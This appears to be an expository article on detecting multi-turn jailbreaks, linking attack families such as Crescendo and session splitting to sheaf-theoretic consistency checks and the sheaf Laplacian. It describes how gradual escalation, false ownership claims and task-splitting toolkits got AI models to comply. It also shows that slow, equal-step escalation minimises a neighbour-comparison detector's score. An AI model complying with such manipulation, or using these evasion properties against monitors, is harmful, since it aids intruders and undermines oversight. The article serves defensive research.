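# Detecting multi-turn manipulation as a failure of local-to-global consistency

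## Multi-turn manipulation and why checking each turn alone fails

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen what users send and what the model writes back. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to break its rules anyway. Early jailbreaks used a single message. A multi-turn jailbreak is spread over several turns, each made up of a message and its reply, and no turn has to look harmful on its own.

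A filter that scores turns one at a time can miss such an attack because the evidence lies in the trajectory, the ordered sequence of turns. One proposed remedy draws on the mathematics of sheaf theory and contextuality theory, which both study cases where pieces agree wherever they overlap but cannot be combined into a single consistent whole. A conversation that fails inspection as a whole, even though each turn passes, looks at first like an example of this. How much the mathematics can help with detection depends on whether it really is one.

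### Two harmless examples

Suppose a company gives its staff a writing assistant with a rule against mocking colleagues. An employee asks for a warm farewell speech for someone who is leaving, then for a little teasing in the second paragraph. The employee then asks for more teasing and less praise, and after a few more rounds only ridicule remains. The assistant would have refused to write that speech at the start, but each request only adjusted the previous draft.

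Suppose an assistant runs a puzzle hunt. It stores a five-letter password, and its rules allow hints but forbid giving the password away. A player asks for the first letter, and some time later for the third. Each letter is a fair hint on its own, but all five together give away the password. The player could also recruit four friends and have each person ask for one letter, so that no single conversation would contain more than one letter.

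The speech is an example of drift, where a trajectory gradually moves away from its starting topic, task or policy. The password is an example of accumulation, where acceptable parts that don't contradict one another add up to harm.

### The families of attack

The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and tested it on the main public chatbots of the time. The attack opens with a general question about the subject and then escalates step by step, each time referring back to the model's replies.

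Many variants followed. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and sorted them into four families by where the attacker organizes the harmful aim. A method can belong to more than one family.

| Family | What the attacker arranges | What a defender usually has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content and order of the questions, including a request broken into innocent-looking parts | The whole conversation |
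| Strategy refinement | The plan of attack, often revised in the light of the model's replies | The whole conversation, though for some methods one turn is enough |
| Trajectory branching | Several related attempts at one target, with lessons from each guiding the others | The related attempts together |
| Session splitting | Parts of the aim sent to separate conversations, with the outputs combined elsewhere | All the linked conversations |

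The farewell speech belongs in the top row. The password example does too when one player asks for all five letters in one conversation, but it becomes session splitting when the four friends are involved.

Li and colleagues draw their main claim about defence from this sorting: the way an attacker organizes intent determines how much context anyone needs to detect it. For each of the 45 methods, they coded the least context that exposes the aim, which is one full session for 28 methods, several linked sessions or branches for 11, and a single turn for only six. They conclude that safety checks confined to one turn are "structurally insufficient". They reached this conclusion by analysing how the methods work and ran no detectors, so the counts show how much context detection requires but not how often a real filter misses an attack.

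Their experiments instead examined why the attacks succeed. Li and colleagues tested whether a long conversation weakens the effect of a model's training, whatever the conversation contains. They put the same forbidden requests to several models in three ways: outright, with up to ten rephrased attempts after refusals, and at the end of a gradual approach from safe topics. Rephrasing the request after refusals raised the success rate only slightly, from 12% to 18% on GPT-4o and from 34% to 37% on Llama-3. With the gradual approach, the rates were 71% and 96%.

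A further experiment fixed the number of turns and changed only the order of the preparatory questions, which were graded for malice. Attacks with steadily rising malice succeeded 82% of the time on Llama-3, compared with 48% for a random order and 46% for mild questions throughout. But on Vicuna-7b the mild questions did exactly as well as the rising ones, and on Mistral the random order did. Where order affects an attack's success, it should also be useful for detection, and a detector that keeps only an unordered set of turn scores loses that information.

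Splitting a harmful task across sessions raises the attack success rate further. *Magnet* (2026) compared three ways of delivering such a task to AI agents. The average success rate was 18.7% for a single request, 26% when the parts arrived as turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new agent. The rates varied a lot by model and task. *Magnet* treats the increase from 26% to 37.4% as a direct measure of what a defender loses by failing to connect sessions. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the experiment counted successful attacks and the models also refused less often as the parts were spread out.

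### What attackers' own logs show

Researchers design their attacks to make a point, and criminals may work differently. On 4 August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs from machines that attackers had used to run AI coding tools. The attackers had accidentally exposed this material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

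Talos found that attackers used simple methods rather than elaborate encoding or trickery. Often an attacker just claimed to own the system under attack, or called the work a security competition or a bug bounty (a paid search for flaws), and the model complied. Others split risky work across sessions and files. The clearest case was a toolkit named Hephaestus, which divided whole intrusions among more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 written playbooks, with no agent holding the full objective. Talos attributes the toolkit's success to guardrails that "evaluate each request on its own", and found little or no sign that any model objected.

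The study doesn't establish how common splitting is, because it covers only attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed. It also gives no success rate for each method. It does show that memory is a limited defence, since an attacker can falsely claim ownership in one sentence, and earlier turns help only if something in them conflicts with the claim. In one case, a model called a bulk-mail operator's plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection when the operator answered that the recipients were former users of the operator's own site. That contradicted the operator's description elsewhere of the same address lists as separate third-party audiences. The fragments of a Hephaestus intrusion did not have to contradict each other, because they were parts of one coherent plan.

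### Drift without an attacker

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, and each of its turns is one action and its result. Agents can drift from their task without being manipulated. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal through actions that may each be locally reasonable. For example, an agent may keep searching a topic after it has found what it needs. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) names two causes: a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or email, and an agent interpreting a vague subgoal too broadly. Over hundreds or thousands of interactions, drift can be slow enough to leave "no detectable anomaly at any single time step" (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses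 in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026). Drift can also spread between agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents held to their goal under direct pressure but often lost it after receiving the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

### Detectors and how to score them

A per-turn detector scores each turn without using the earlier ones. A stateful detector also uses information from earlier turns. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes such defences as reasoning over a buffer of past queries and responses. Several stateful detectors already exist, including the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which scores a model's output in the context of the full conversation, and the rule-based monitor in *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to check patterns across turns.

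Evaluations of detectors often use five measures. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a detector flags. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

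Suppositional figures show how precision depends on the share of attacks in the data. If a detector flags 80 of 100 attacks and 50 of 1,000 harmless conversations, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Its precision is 80 out of 130, or about 62%, and its F1 is about 0.70. If the same 100 attacks were among 100,000 harmless conversations, which is closer to ordinary traffic, recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same, but the detector would flag 5,000 harmless conversations along with the 80 attacks, and precision would fall below 2%.

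All of this assumes that someone has labelled whole conversations. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) does so because a reply that looks benign alone can be harmful given what came before it.

Making a per-turn detector more sensitive also makes it flag more harmless conversations. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes this difficulty, with 109 attack turns scattered over about 1,100 sessions. About 1,000 of those sessions contain no attack, and a per-turn classifier raises its false alarms there.

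When testing a detector, the choice of harmless conversations matters as much as the choice of attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a detector called GradSafe to conversations. GradSafe computes how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters, and compares that change with the one typical of unsafe prompts. With windows of three user turns, the detector separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from synthetic harmless chats with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when the harmless conversations were 2,000 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The alarm threshold that worked for the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of these real ones.

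In the same experiments, windows of a single user turn worked best on real chats and longer windows did worse, which complicates the case against per-turn detection. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless turns diluting the signal from the few unsafe ones. Human attackers often seem to send one message that gives the attack away, but Crescendo does not. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, single-turn windows did no better than chance, and longer windows ranked the attacks below ordinary chats. The longer windows only added text to a score designed for one prompt, and the detector had no access to the model's replies, on which Crescendo depends.

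### The proposal as an argument

The case for sheaves and contextuality as detectors has four steps:

1. In gradual manipulation, each turn passes a local check.
2. The whole conversation fails a global check.
3. Sheaves and contextuality measure the gap between local and global agreement.
4. So they should detect manipulation.

Premise 1 holds for Crescendo and for well-split tasks. It fails for the six methods that Li and colleagues classify as turn-level and, if the GradSafe results are representative, for many human-written attacks. A detector built on this argument would therefore also need an ordinary filter. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since a conversation counts as a jailbreak when someone who had the whole conversation and the rules would call it a violation.

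The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which refers to a gap between local and global consistency. For example, any two of the statements "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carla" and "Carla is taller than Anna" can be true together, but all three cannot. Both theories quantify this kind of failure. The sheaf Laplacian is a matrix that adds up the disagreement between neighbours in a network, and *The Sheaf Laplacian* (2026) presents it as a way to find anomalies in the form of "broken relational contracts". The contextual fraction runs from 0 to 1 and gives the smallest share of a set of observed statistics that no single joint distribution can explain. The software package in *ConteXtuAlity* (2026) computes it.

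The published work closest to the whole argument is *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026). They had language models interpret pairs of ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", under different personas, and applied a test from quantum physics to the answers. In 35.6% of 1,621 experimental settings, the result exceeded the limit for answers based on fixed meanings that don't depend on context. They infer that guardrails that ignore context can never be enough for safety. But their experiment included no conversations, attacks or detectors, and as of December 2026 no published test of a sheaf or contextuality detector on multi-turn jailbreak data is known.

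Detection then depends on what "consistent" means. In the mathematics, pieces are consistent when one whole reproduces them all, whereas a conversation is consistent with a safety policy when it does nothing the policy forbids. The password's five letters fit together into exactly one word, so a measure of disagreement among them is zero even though the conversation has broken the rule. The farewell speech is less clear-cut. Each draft follows naturally from the one before, and a conflict appears only when the detector compares the last draft with the original request or the company's rule. Somebody has to build in that comparison, which a much simpler program could also make.

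## When local agreement guarantees a consistent whole

In sheaf theory, whether pieces fit into a consistent whole depends on the data each piece carries and how the pieces overlap. For some patterns of overlap, agreement between neighbours guarantees a consistent whole. Reading a conversation in a sliding window produces one of those patterns.

### Pieces and wholes

Suppose a monitor reads a five-turn conversation three turns at a time, first turns 1–3, then 2–4, then 3–5. These windows form a cover, a set of overlapping pieces that together include every turn. For each turn, the monitor records one fact, such as whether the user claims to own the computer system under discussion (1 for yes, 0 for no).

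A local section assigns data to one piece of the cover, for example 0, 0, 1 to turns 1–3. A restriction map converts a piece's data into a form that can be compared with a neighbour's. Here it drops the turns that the neighbour lacks, so 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 1 on turns 2 and 3. Two local sections agree if their restrictions to the shared turns are equal. A global section assigns data to all five turns and reproduces every local section. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues, 2015) applies the same definitions to physical measurements, database tables and systems of constraints.

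The sheaf condition combines separatedness and gluing. Separatedness means that at most one global section fits a given set of local sections. Gluing means that at least one fits whenever the local sections agree on every overlap. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, expresses both conditions using a map from each possible state of the world to the local views it produces. Separatedness holds if no two states produce the same set of views, and gluing holds if every set of views that agree on their overlaps comes from some state.

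Both halves hold when the monitor records a single value for each turn. If the windows agree on every turn they share, their values combine into exactly one whole. Either half can fail only when the monitor records richer data, such as the set of values each window allows or a probability distribution over those values.

### Three checks that cannot all hold

Let A, B and C be three yes-or-no facts, and let three checks each cover two of them.

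| Piece | Check | Allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A = B | 00, 11 |
| B and C | B = C | 00, 11 |
| A and C | A ≠ C | 01, 10 |

Each fact can be 0 or 1 in both of the pieces that contain it, so the pieces agree on every overlap. Any two checks can also hold together. Setting all three facts to 0 satisfies A = B and B = C. Setting only C to 1 satisfies A = B and A ≠ C, and setting only B and C to 1 satisfies B = C and A ≠ C. But no assignment satisfies all three checks, because A = B and B = C force A = C. This is a gluing failure, in which the local data agree on every overlap but don't come from any global section. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* describes the smallest shape on which probability distributions can fail in this way, which is the triangle.

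Heng points out that the pieces pass the comparison only because each one lists every pair it allows. If each piece had to contain a single pair, the first two might both contain 00. The third would then have to contain 01 or 10, and either would contradict a neighbour about a shared fact. The text of a conversation consists of single, fixed values, so the recorded turns cannot form such a triangle by themselves, although separate judgements about how the turns relate to one another can.

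The triangle extends to loops of any length. Abramsky and colleagues describe "Liar cycles", which reduce to the equations x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and so on, ending with the requirement that the last variable differ from x₁. In a cycle of ten equations, any nine can be true at once but all ten cannot, so a detector that checks every group of nine misses the contradiction. Heng proves that no fixed group size is enough for every kind of constraint. For some kinds, though, a fixed size is enough, such as convex regions in d-dimensional space, where it is sufficient to check every group of d + 1.

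A failure that involves the whole loop can still take little computation to find. For a Liar cycle, a program can set x₁ to 0, use the equations to compute each variable in turn, and check whether the last equation gives x₁ the same value.

### The acyclicity theorem

The shape of the cover alone determines whether such failures are possible. A cover is acyclic if it has a join tree, which is a tree whose nodes are the pieces and in which, for every variable, the pieces containing it form a connected part of the tree. The triangle has no join tree, because any tree on three pieces is a line, and the two pieces at its ends share a variable that the middle piece lacks.

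Lecture slides by the computer scientist Jeffrey Ullman give a simple test for whether a cover is acyclic. The test repeatedly deletes any variable that appears in only one piece and any piece that lies inside another. If this removes everything, the cover is acyclic.

For the windows 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5, the test first deletes turn 1, which appears only in the first window. The remaining turns of that window, 2 and 3, are both in the second window, so the test deletes the first window. It removes the second window in the same way, then deletes the turns of the last window one by one. The test cannot start on the triangle, because every letter appears in two pieces and no piece lies inside another.

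Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983), in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, proved the central theorem for relations, which are tables of allowed combinations like the one above. Tables that agree pairwise are guaranteed to come from one table over all the variables if and only if the cover is acyclic.

Vorob'ev (1962) had already proved a matching theorem for probability distributions in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, with game theory in mind. He called his condition on the cover regularity. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) showed that regularity is equivalent to acyclicity and proved one theorem that includes both results. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (2023) shows that cyclic covers allow failures for a still wider range of data.

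A cycle makes a gluing failure possible but doesn't make it certain. Ullman gives an example with three small tables:

| A, B | B, C | C, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 |
| 6, 7 | 7, 8 | 8, 0 |

Every row has a partner in each of the other tables, but no combination of rows is consistent. Starting from A = 0 leads to B = 1, then C = 2, then A = 3, which contradicts the start. Likewise, starting from A = 3 leads to A = 6, and starting from A = 6 leads to A = 0. If the last entry is 9 instead of 0, pairwise comparison reveals the problem, but it eliminates only one row at a time, so longer tables take more steps.

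Cycles also make consistency harder to check when the tables record how often each combination occurs. According to *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020), testing whether such tables share a common whole takes polynomial time on a fixed acyclic cover. On a fixed cyclic cover the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Why sliding windows always glue

Sliding windows can be glued together from left to right. When the monitor reaches turns 3–5, the new window shares only turns 3 and 4 with everything already read, and the previous window contains both. If the new window agrees with the previous one, it agrees with everything assembled so far, and the monitor can add it and continue. Atserias and Kolaitis prove the general theorem by adding pieces in an order where each new piece's overlap with the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier piece,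 and *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) builds a joint probability distribution in the same way.

For probability distributions, the joint distribution is the product of the window distributions divided by the product of the overlap distributions. With windows of two turns in a four-turn conversation, the formula is:

P(1, 2, 3, 4) = P(1, 2) × P(2, 3) × P(3, 4) ÷ [P(2) × P(3)]

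The division is needed because turns 2 and 3 each appear in two windows and would otherwise count twice. The formula is the same as drawing the first window at random, then each later turn according to its probability given the overlap.

Made-up figures for three turns show how this works. Suppose that in both windows, turns 1–2 and turns 2–3, the pairs 00 and 11 have probability 0.4 each and the pairs 01 and 10 have 0.1 each. Both windows then give turn 2 an equal chance of being 0 or 1, so they agree on the overlap. The probability of 000 is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.32. The full result is:

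| Turns 1, 2, 3 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The probabilities add up to 1. Adding those of 000 and 001 gives 0.40, the original probability of 00 in the first window, and similar sums give the other original window probabilities.

A detector that only compares neighbouring windows can therefore never encounter a gluing failure. It can still find conflicting results for a turn that two windows share, such as when a judge model rates turn 4 harmless in one window and harmful in the next. Finding this kind of local conflict requires no theory of how local pieces form a whole.

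The same limit applies to a detector that rereads the growing transcript, scoring turn 1, then turns 1–2, then turns 1–3. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) uses the same nested structure to study how people resolve ambiguity. Each context contains the one before it, so the last contains them all. If the contexts agree, the last context's distribution is the global one, which rules out contextuality. The study instead predicts reading times from signalling, a change in the answer statistics for one question that depends on which other questions are asked.

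Gluing guarantees that a whole exists but not that there is only one. Vorob'ev (1963), in *Markov Measures and Markov Extensions*, showed that exactly one of the possible wholes is Markov, meaning roughly that distant parts are related only through the parts between them. This is the whole that the formula produces. In the example, turns 1 and 3 differ with probability 0.32 under the formula, but other distributions have exactly the same window statistics:

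- If 000 and 111 have probability 0.4 each and 010 and 101 have 0.1 each, turns 1 and 3 never differ.
- If 000 and 111 have probability 0.3 each and 001, 011, 100 and 110 have 0.1 each, turns 1 and 3 differ with probability 0.4.

The range widens as the conversation gets longer. If every neighbouring pair differs with probability 0.2, then by turn 6 the window statistics are consistent with the last turn always matching the first, and also with it never matching. A detector that keeps only these statistics can't distinguish a conversation that stays near its starting point from one that has drifted away. For sliding windows, then, separatedness is the half of the sheaf condition that fails.

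### Comparisons that close a loop

A designer can introduce a cycle by adding comparisons. In a nine-turn conversation, comparing each turn with the next gives eight links in a line. Also comparing turn 9 with turn 1 turns the line into a cycle.

Suppose a judge model compares drafts of the farewell speech that becomes ridicule, two at a time, and decides whether they serve the same purpose. It might answer "same" for all eight neighbouring pairs and "different" for the extra link between drafts 1 and 9. These nine answers form a Liar cycle, in which any eight can be true together but all nine cannot.

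The number of independent loops in a connected network is the number of links minus the number of nodes plus one. The line has 8 − 9 + 1 = 0 independent loops and the ring has one. Comparing every later turn with turn 1, as well as with its neighbours, gives 15 links and seven independent loops. Comparing all pairs gives 36 links and 28 independent loops. Heng proves that one check per independent loop is enough when each link carries a reversible translation, such as "same" or "different".

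Loops also arise when a system obtains the same information by different routes. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of one beam. The first converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. The second converts that to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. The third converts back to metres and gets 1.016 metres. Each conversion looks plausible, and the error appears only when the length is converted back to metres. A conversation monitor could have a similar loop if it took the user's role from the transcript, a summary of the transcript and a tool log, and then compared each pair of records.

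A third way to create a loop is to ask a model the same questions in different combinations. Asking about A and B, then B and C, then C and D, and finally D and A creates a loop of four questions. Abramsky and colleagues show that a Liar cycle of this length has the same structure as the Popescu–Rohrlich box, a standard example in contextuality theory.

It is less clear how much a loop failure helps to detect manipulation. In the speech example, comparing drafts 1 and 9 already reveals the change, without checking the loop. Harmless conversations can fail in the same way, because "same purpose" allows small differences that add up. For example, a chat that moves from a recipe to a shopping list and then to a holiday budget could produce eight "same" answers and one "different".

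### When different situations look the same

Heng uses the term "observation aliasing" for the failure of separatedness, where two different situations produce the same view. Aliasing doesn't always matter. Heng's main theorem is that a policy that acts only on what it observes can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every possible observation, some action is valid in all the situations that could produce it. The policy must do the same thing in every situation that looks the same. If one action is valid in all of them, the policy can choose it. Otherwise, whatever it does will be wrong in at least one.

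In the puzzle hunt, a new visitor asks for the third letter of the password. The visitor may be playing alone or may be the last of five people pooling their letters. If the assistant's rules let it refuse any hint, refusing is valid in both cases, so the theorem presents no obstacle. Refusing does make the assistant less useful.

The test is stricter if missed attacks and false alarms both count as errors. The detector must then pass the lone player and flag the fifth member of the group, but no single verdict does both. Heng proves that with k look-alike situations whose valid actions don't overlap, even a random strategy can't guarantee a success rate above 1/k, which is one half here.

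Adding judges or giving them more time to reason can't lift this limit if they all work from the same view. In Heng's experiments, no model did significantly better than chance while the deciding event stayed hidden. One extra bit recording whether linked visitors have already received the other four letters would settle the puzzle case. If four situations looked alike but each needed a different action, it would take two bits to tell them apart, and with only one bit the guarantee would still be no better than one half.

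Even a complete memory of the conversation cannot resolve some aliasing, such as that created by the false claims of ownership in the attackers' logs. Telling an intruder from an honest administrator requires an observation from outside the conversation, such as a record of who owns the server. Heng shows that tools for making such observations help exactly when their results divide the look-alike situations into groups in which one action is valid for every situation.

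### How a hub restores the tree

A hub is a piece that stores the information the other pieces share. Suciu (2026) uses the triangle as an example in a database course. Three tables over x and y, y and z, and z and x form a cycle, but adding a fourth table over x, y and z makes the cover acyclic. The three original tables lie inside the fourth, so the deletion test removes them immediately. The join tree is a star with the fourth table, the hub, at its centre.

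With the hub, a pairwise comparison can find the contradiction among A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. The hub must hold at least one combination of all three values, and every such combination breaks one of the checks, so the hub will disagree with at least one of the pieces. Heng uses this to explain why teams of agents often work well when they all report to an orchestrator that holds the shared information.

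But the hub has to be larger than the pieces it replaces. A hub covering all nine turns would have to allow for 512 combinations of yes-or-no values. For the ring of nine turns, however, the monitor only has to remember turn 1. It can read turns 1, 2 and 3 together, then 1, 3 and 4, then 1, 4 and 5, and so on up to 1, 8 and 9. These seven pieces form a line and have only eight combinations each. The cover is acyclic because turn 1 appears in every piece and each of the other turns appears in either one piece or two neighbouring ones.

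With this memory, the monitor no longer needs a separate loop check. In the speech example, it carries forward the conclusion that each draft has the same purpose as draft 1. The last piece then contains the whole contradiction, because it includes that conclusion for draft 8, the answer that drafts 8 and 9 are the same, and the answer that drafts 1 and 9 are different. In general, Heng notes, the computation needed for exact checking grows exponentially with the number of variables that a program has to consider together, but not with the length of the conversation.

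A hub also helps with a failure that involves no loop. In Heng's example, two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. They have no variables in common, so they cannot disagree, yet together they exceed the budget. Heng counts this as a gluing failure, which is consistent with the acyclicity theorem because Heng defines a whole more narrowly. Beeri and colleagues accept any table over all the variables, and Vorob'ev accepts any joint distribution, while Heng accepts only totals within the budget. Once a global rule excludes some wholes, gluing can fail even on an acyclic cover. The five letters of the password fail in the same way if the definition of a whole includes the rule against revealing the word. Comparing neighbours never detects such a failure, but checking a ledger that holds the total and the rule does.

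The value of a hub therefore depends on what it stores. By Heng's criterion, a summary allows every proposed action to be judged correctly if and only if it never merges two situations with different valid actions. Suppose no single player may receive all five letters of the password. A record of whether a player has received any letters is too coarse. A count of the letters received is also too coarse, because after four letters, repeating one of them is harmless but giving the fifth is not, and the count is four in both cases.

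Checking the next request requires distinguishing six cases: one in which every letter is allowed, and one for each of the five letters that could be forbidden. Updating the memory without rereading the transcript requires storing the set of letters already given. The 31 permitted sets fit into five bits.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of fields is NP-hard in general, so designers can't expect an efficient method that always finds it. Heng describes a practical alternative in which a program searches for two situations that the memory merges but the rules treat differently, adds a field that separates them, and repeats until it finds no more such pairs. The guarantee covers only the situations the designer included in the model. If the designer never considered that players might pool their letters, the program will accept a memory that tracks each player separately, and the player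 with four friends will still get the password.

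## Measuring disagreement with the sheaf Laplacian

Two turns of a conversation rarely match exactly, so a monitor that only tests for exact agreement will nearly always find a mismatch. The sheaf Laplacian measures how much the turns disagree. *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves* (Hansen and Ghrist, 2018) sets out the theory. The data are lists of numbers and the restriction maps are matrices, so computing the disagreement takes only ordinary matrix arithmetic.

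### From a conversation to a cellular sheaf

A cellular sheaf is a graph with a vector space on each node and edge, and linear restriction maps from nodes to their edges. To build one on a conversation, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Each turn becomes a node.
2. Each pair of turns that the monitor will compare becomes an edge.
3. Each node gets a vector that describes its turn. This is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Each edge gets a space for the features on which the monitor compares its two turns.
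4. Each end of each edge gets a restriction map, a matrix that converts the turn's vector into those features.

Hansen and Ghrist illustrate the idea with people who influence one another's opinions, and call the space on an edge a "discourse space". *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026), which presents a software library for neural networks built on sheaves, uses the same example. Each node has a private space of opinions, and the restriction map describes how the node expresses them in the space it shares with a neighbour.

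Suppose a judge model scores three drafts of the farewell speech for ridicule on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores are 0, 0.2 and 1. Each node then holds one number. The monitor compares draft 1 with draft 2 and draft 2 with draft 3. The restriction maps are identities, so they leave the numbers unchanged.

The coboundary δ is the matrix that turns node data into disagreements. For each edge, it applies the restriction maps at both ends and subtracts one result from the other. Here its rows are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), so the scores x = (0, 0.2, 1) give δx = (0.2, 0.8).

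The Dirichlet energy is the sum of the squared disagreements, 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Some papers, including *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), halve this sum, which would give 0.34 here.

The sheaf Laplacian is L = δᵀδ, where δᵀ is δ with its rows and columns exchanged. For the three drafts, its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The product xᵀLx gives the energy again, 0.68. The product Lx has one entry per draft, which measures how much that draft's score differs from its neighbours' scores. The entry for draft 2 is 2 × 0.2 − 0 − 1 = −0.6, because its score is well below the average of its neighbours' scores.

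Embeddings work the same way as single scores. With identity maps, the energy is the sum over all edges of the squared distance between the two embeddings each edge connects. *Sheaf-Laplacian Obstruction and Projection Hardness for Cross-Modal Compatibility on a Modality-Independent Site* (2026) points out that in this case the sheaf Laplacian is the ordinary graph Laplacian. A detector with identity maps therefore gains nothing from sheaf theory, since a few lines of code that add up squared distances would produce the same score.

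### The nearest consistent whole

H0 is the space of global sections, which are the assignments with zero energy. With identity maps on a connected graph, an assignment has zero energy only if every turn holds the same vector. Any change in a conversation's content makes the energy positive, so positive energy alone does not indicate manipulation.

Hansen and Ghrist prove that if an assignment x changes at the rate −Lx, it converges to the nearest global section, which is the closest assignment with zero energy. This process is a form of repeated averaging in which each node's data move towards its neighbours'. The three drafts' scores all converge to their average of 0.4, and the squared distance from the original scores is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.56.

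The energy of 0.68 measures the disagreement across the chosen edges, and the squared distance of 0.56 measures how much the data would have to change to remove that disagreement. The two numbers are close for three drafts, but the gap between them grows in a long, slow escalation.

### Why slow escalation scores low

Suppose a conversation moves a total distance D from its starting position in n equal steps, and the monitor compares only neighbouring turns. Each step has length D/n and contributes D²/n² to the energy. There are n steps, so:

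energy = n × D²/n² = D²/n

With D = 1, the energy is 1 for a single jump, 0.25 for four steps and 0.10 for ten. The conversation ends in the same place each time, but the energy is lower when it takes more steps to get there.

Equal steps in a straight line are also the best choice for an attacker who wants to avoid this detector. Their energy is D²/n, which is the minimum for covering a distance D in n steps, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Crescendo and similar attacks escalate gradually for other reasons, but this brings them close to the minimum.

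A harmless conversation can have higher energy than an attack. Suppose a conversation stays on one subject but alternates between two phrasings at a distance of 0.2. After ten steps its energy is 10 × 0.04 = 0.40, four times that of the ten-step escalation. A threshold low enough to catch the escalation would also flag this conversation.

Choosing different edges changes the result. The table shows several scores, all computed with identity maps, for an escalation of total length 1 in equal steps.

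| Score | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, neighbouring turns only | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Energy, every later turn compared with the first | 1.875 | 3.85 |
| Energy, all pairs of turns | 3.125 | 12.1 |
| Squared distance to the nearest global section | 0.625 | 1.10 |

Only the first score, the energy, falls as the escalation slows. The eigenvalues of L explain why it differs from the squared distance in the last row. Each eigenvalue is the energy of a basic pattern of unit size, and every assignment is a combination of these patterns. The energy is at least the smallest positive eigenvalue times the squared distance to the nearest global section. On a chain, that eigenvalue is 0.38 for five turns and 0.08 for eleven. The ratio of energy to squared distance is 0.40 for the five-turn escalation and 0.09 for the eleven-turn one, so steady drift is close to the pattern with the smallest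 positive eigenvalue.

In the second row, the turn after k steps is at a distance of kD/n from the start. The squares of these distances sum to D²(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n), which grows roughly in proportion to n. This solves the problem of slow escalation, but the score is now just the sum of squared distances from an anchor, the first turn. It can be computed without restriction maps, a Laplacian or any theory of gluing.

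This score also flags any lasting change of subject. If a harmless chat moves a distance of 0.7 after its first turn and stays there for ten turns, it scores 10 × 0.49 = 4.9, more than the ten-step attack. After another ten turns it scores 9.8, so length alone can push a conversation over the threshold. Dividing by the number of edges removes most of the effect of length, but the harmless chat still scores 0.49, higher than the two escalations at 0.47 and 0.385.

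A designer may prefer an anchor outside the conversation, such as the system's rules. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (Yokoyama, 2026) adds a fixed reference of this kind to a sheaf, which amounts to adding a node joined to all the others. The paper shows that two references can give different results even when the original sheaf and its Laplacian are unchanged. The reference therefore supplies the information about what should count as a departure.

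### The consistency radius

Robinson (2018), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, measures disagreement with a consistency radius, which requires distances between pieces of data but not vector spaces. Each overlap has its own recorded value, and the radius is the largest distance, over all overlaps, between that value and a value that a restriction map sends there.

If each overlap in the speech example holds the midpoint of the two neighbouring scores, the overlap values are 0.1 and 0.6. Drafts 1 and 2 each differ from the first value by 0.1, and drafts 2 and 3 each differ from the second by 0.4. The consistency radius is the largest of these distances, 0.4. Robinson also gives a version that uses the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With midpoints on the overlaps, the square of this version is half the Dirichlet energy, or 0.34.

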